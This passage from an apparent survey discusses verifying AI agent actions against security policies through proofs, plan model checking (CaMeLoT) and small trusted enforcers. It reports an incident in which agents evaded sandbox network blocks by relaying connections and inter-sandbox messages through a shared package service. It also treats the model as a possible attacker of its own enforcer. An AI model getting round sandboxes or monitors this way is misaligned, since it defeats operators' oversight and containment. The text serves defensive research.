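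However, if an agent can't prove a program safe, it can add a guard before each write, as with the boot sector, which makes the program easy to prove safe. So for policies like this one, requiring a proof doesn't prevent any permitted task.

A proof can also cover every possible run of a program, whereas a monitor observes only one. For example, a host could allow the early fetch that Blockaid blocked if it had a proof that the online shop Spree never reveals an order to the wrong user.

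Researchers have begun to adapt the idea to agents. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an agent must prove that each call complies with a contract before the call can run. The agent can change its strategy at any time because it doesn't have to prove anything about the strategy. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes something similar for commitments that agents keep over time, with each proof tied to a particular state. Its central argument has been checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but a distributed implementation is still future work.

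*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) leaves the search to the host. The agent states its action in a strict format, and a solver searches for a case in which the action is consistent with the safety rules. This is enough if the solver has all the relevant facts. If it has no record of whether Ben attends event 6, showing him the event's title is consistent with the policy, because he attends the event in some possible calendar. A proof of compliance would also have to cover the calendars in which he doesn't attend.

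### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL's agents write a complete plan before they read untrusted data, so a program can examine the plan before any tool runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model checker, which explores every path through a finite description of a system. The agent doesn't have to supply a proof. If the plan can break a rule, the model checker returns a path that breaks it, and the agent uses that path to repair the plan.

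Suppose Ben's company requires that whenever the assistant cancels an event, it must later notify the attendees. The assistant plans:

```
cancel(5)
if starts_today(5):
    notify(attendees(5))
```

The model checker finds the path on which the event doesn't start today and nobody gets a message. The assistant can fix this by moving the last line out of the `if`. CaMeLoT can check this rule because the whole plan is available in advance, whereas a monitor that can only stop the agent couldn't enforce it. The check only verifies that the plan calls `notify`, and the call itself could still fail.

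To keep the description finite, CaMeLoT ignores the conditions in branches and loops and treats either outcome as possible, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It also can't check rules that depend on facts known only at runtime, such as who can read a file, and leaves those to CaMeL.

CaMeLoT could express 22 of 28 CaMeL policies from AgentDojo. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the two systems on 97 tasks. In 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under either system. The systems made the same decision on 59 of the other 75. In a separate test with seven rules for handling security incidents, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen these rules to go beyond CaMeL, so the result shows what CaMeLoT can express rather than how often such violations occur.

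CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request. A model selects from a list of templates, such as "A must happen before B", and a program turns the selection into a formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the exact set of required data-changing actions in 85 of the 97 tasks. When models wrote formulas without templates, GPT-4.1 nano produced 182 valid ones out of 655 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 551 out of 554. A formula counted as valid if its syntax and names were correct, so a valid formula can still express the wrong rule.

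### Growing capability on both sides

As agents improve, a fixed menu leaves out more of the useful actions that the policy allows. *U*, the set of useful actions, grows because the agent can complete tasks that were previously too hard for it, while *L*, the set of actions the system lets through, stays the same. With a wide interface, the growing danger is actions that are in *L* but not in *S*, the set the policy allows. These may have been there from the start, but a better agent finds more of them. Sound enforcement keeps such actions out of *L*, but the agent can still take actions that *S* includes by mistake.

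The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved a gap of this kind. The sandboxes blocked OpenAI's agents from making direct connections, but the agents had access to a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make connections on their behalf. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, they used it to send requests to the wider internet and to exchange messages between sandboxes.

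Better models also help the defenders, and the clearest progress has been in proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reports that a version Lean could check followed a day later. Most proofs an agent would need for its own short programs are far simpler. In mathematics, though, the conjecture is fixed before anyone looks for a proof. An agent can prove only that its program complies with the policy as written, and a capable agent may find a program that complies but does something the policy's author never intended.

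Progress in writing policies is harder to verify than progress in supplying proofs. A small checker can verify a proof from an untrusted agent, but no comparable checker can confirm that a policy matches what people want. If agents write their own policies, someone has to review those policies, or the agents could give themselves permissions they shouldn't have. ActGov and CoDA reduce this risk by finalizing the policy before the agent starts work.

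Enforcers are software, so a flaw in a SQL parser, a sandbox or a proof checker could let an agent bypass even a perfect policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as a possible attacker of the enforcer itself. The enforcer must withstand any request the agent can send, just as an operating system must withstand a hostile program.

When an enforcer is small, its developers have less code to search for such flaws. Proof-carrying code helps because only the checker has to be correct, however complicated the search for the proof was. But the host also needs an accurate description of what programs can do. A proof that limits calls to `write` doesn't protect the disk if a program can fill it another way.

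Fixed rules also make repairs more predictable. If an administrator narrows what a policy allows and the enforcer works correctly, everything the old policy blocked stays blocked. Retraining or revising a model doesn't guarantee this. For example, Anthropic's improved reviewer for Claude Code missed a few attacks that the old one had caught.
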